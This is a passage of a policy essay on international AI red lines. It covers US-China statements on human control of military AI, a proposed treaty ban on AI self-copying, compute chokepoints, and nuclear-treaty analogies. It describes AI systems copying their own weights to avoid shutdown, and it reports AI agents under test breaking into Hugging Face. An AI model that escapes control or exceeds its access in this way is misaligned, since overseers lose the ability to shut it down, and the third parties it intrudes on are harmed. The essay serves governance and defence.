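The United States and China have accepted one red line in principle. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so Biden was restating American policy.

Other countries have had less success in building on it. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States apparently still supported human control, but seems to have objected to letting the General Assembly develop the rule.

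The appeal from the nuclear ban's review conference in December 2026 covers the decision to launch, and WPXI reports that the members also warned about AI in communication and early-warning systems. A president could make the final decision personally and still be relying on a false alarm from an AI system, with only minutes to check it. The 2024 statement does not address that danger. The appeal goes further, but the ban's members have no way to inspect anyone's warning systems.

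Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites from Xinhua, is vaguer and says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

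A Treasury secretary's television interview about a private meeting falls well short of the public statements that bound France to stop testing in the atmosphere. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target, or only that he presses a button when the machine prompts him.

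Two other US-China projects are a little more concrete. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

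Neither project limits what either country may build. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and on 16 November his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. For now, the two governments are trying to avoid accidents while they compete.

### Working through a ban on self-copying

Campaigners worry about AI systems copying themselves, meaning that a system puts its own software and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) on another computer and runs them there without a person's permission. People might then be unable to shut it down because they would not know where all the copies were.

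The organisers' example would forbid anyone to develop a system that is even capable of copying itself. That would be hard to apply, because a system that can install and run software for its user may already have many of the necessary skills. The ban could therefore cover many useful products. Banning only the act of copying would be clearer, but a breach might come to light too late to find the copies. A workable treaty would probably ban the act and also require developers to test for the ability and contain any system that had it.

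**Who could break it.** A government has to decide to lay a minefield, but an AI system could copy itself without anyone having decided that it should. The developer might have been careless, or someone might have downloaded a published model and removed the model's safeguards. An intelligence agency might also want software that spreads by itself. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, a computer worm that spread by itself to reach Iran's centrifuges.

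A treaty on AI red lines would have to make governments responsible for preventing breaches by others, as the Latin American treaty does by requiring members to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear weapons on their territory. But members could police only the companies under their own jurisdiction, and most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

Outsiders would probably find it harder to detect an unauthorised copy of an AI system than a nuclear test or landmine use. Neighbouring countries could measure fallout from France's atmospheric nuclear tests, and seismographs in New Zealand recorded its underground tests. Surgeons saw the injuries landmines caused. An unauthorised copy would leave traces mainly in the records of AI companies and data centres, which outsiders usually cannot see.

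In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. The agents were not known to be copying themselves, and the two companies eventually established what had happened. But if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, or had chosen to keep quiet about it, foreign governments would have had no information to act on.

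Scientists from several countries have suggested a way around this. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would make developers show, through testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross a red line. Landmine campaigners shifted the burden of proof in a similar way when they made generals explain why they needed mines. The requirement would work only if somebody independent could check what developers submit. AI Safety Connect complains that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits.

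**What outsiders control.** Countries outside the United States and China have more to bargain with here than non-nuclear states have ever had over warheads.

- *Markets.* Europe could refuse to let a company sell its models unless it had passed tests for self-copying. The company could still use an untested model internally, where the first escape might well happen.
- *Chip-making equipment.* A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts.
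- *Data-centre sites.* A country can refuse to host a developer that will not accept inspections, much as New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the leaders' call, is building a very large data-centre site with American companies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could use some of these chokepoints. They would track chips from the factory to the user, license large purchases, and build limits into the hardware, although the paper acknowledges that some of the hardware controls are not ready. The controls are meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, which takes an enormous number of chips. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer, so chip controls would do much less to stop an existing model from spreading.

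As with the nuclear ban, the political difficulty is dependence on the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and Taiwan relies on it for arms. They would find it hard to cut off American companies over a treaty that Washington opposed. The United States could also retaliate, because Dutch chip-making machines contain American technology. Host countries would also have to worry that a developer they turned away could build in its own country.

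The leading powers would lose very little from a ban on unauthorised copying of AI systems. A company does not profit from losing control of its product, and its engineers could still approve as many copies as they wanted. Governments would give up some options in cyberwarfare, but they have other ways to attack a computer network. The ban therefore meets two conditions that helped the landmine treaty influence countries that had not joined: the forbidden thing is of little use, and it has a good substitute.

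Accepting inspection would be a bigger sacrifice for them. A foreign inspector who could confirm that a model was contained might also learn how it worked, which both governments regard as a national secret. A ban on systems improving themselves, which the organisers' example puts in the same sentence, would be a bigger sacrifice still. Companies are racing to automate AI research because it could put them ahead of everyone else. In that respect, the ban would resemble a ban on nuclear weapons more than a ban on landmines.

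If the earlier treaties are any guide, Washington and Beijing might well accept a bare promise to prevent unauthorised copying, whoever first proposed it. They would probably resist inspections, and would almost certainly reject limits on AI self-improvement set by outsiders unless they had come to fear it themselves. A government could also sincerely mean to keep the promise on copying and still fail, a weakness the landmine treaty lacks.

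### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop most of it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

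One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the leading powers see restraint as in their own interest. The record of the treaties fits this view quite well, since the nuclear powers mostly accepted outsiders' proposals when they had little use for what they were giving up.

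The comparison also offers some encouragement to people who want to act early. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. The shock of a new technology made those discussions possible, though most of the proposals failed.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement to limit the computing power used in AI training might end. He assumes that China and all the NATO countries have signed, a far more favourable start than the nuclear ban had. Even so, he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, since the other members could do little to punish them. Supporters of the nuclear ban rely on the same concern for reputation.

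Like Russia's neighbours in the landmine treaty, a member of an AI agreement might want to leave because of a country outside it, in this case one that was catching up. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about the time the fastest large data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond in time. That is shorter than either the landmine treaty or the nuclear ban requires. A short notice period makes joining less risky but also makes the agreement easier to abandon in a crisis.

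*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the means to halt AI development before they agree on whether to use them. The paper calls these means an "off switch", made up of laws, institutions and the ability to monitor chips. Countries other than the United States and China could start building some of it now. An AI agreement without those two countries need not share the nuclear ban's difficulty with verification, because chip-producing countries know a great deal about chips.

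### Two ways to read early rules by outsiders

On an optimistic reading, whoever writes the first rules sets the terms that others later adopt. Irish proposals led to the NPT, and Latin American governments drafted a promise not to attack their zone that all five nuclear-weapon states eventually ratified. The powers also agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of orbit before they had put any there. AI rules could benefit from similar timing if governments agreed on them before companies and armies came to depend on what the rules forbade. European law also gives foreign companies a commercial reason to comply.

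On a pessimistic reading, such rules bind only countries that pose no danger. None of the first 20 countries to sign the leaders' call is home to a leading AI developer, just as no member of the nuclear ban had warheads to give up. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasts the middle powers, which want rules for everyone, with Washington and Beijing, which have set up a private channel between themselves.

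This reading is more discouraging for AI than for nuclear weapons. A zone keeps warheads off its members' soil even if the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. If a country banned dangerous AI systems from its data centres, one could still copy itself onto the country's computers from abroad. Governments also have less time to agree on AI limits, because AI systems change greatly within a year, and it took twelve years for all five nuclear powers to ratify the Latin American promise.

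The record supports the optimistic reading for narrow rules that the leading powers can accept without giving up much, and the pessimistic reading for rules that would make them give up an advantage. Outsiders could write one such narrow rule for the US-China incident channel. The Tribune observes that the two governments share no definition of an AI incident, so it is unclear when either should use the channel. Middle powers could agree among themselves on what counts as a serious incident, including any case of an AI system copying itself without permission, and on how quickly to report it. Washington and Beijing could then borrow the definition without joining any agreement. If they did, it would be good evidence that the optimists are right about at least narrow rules.
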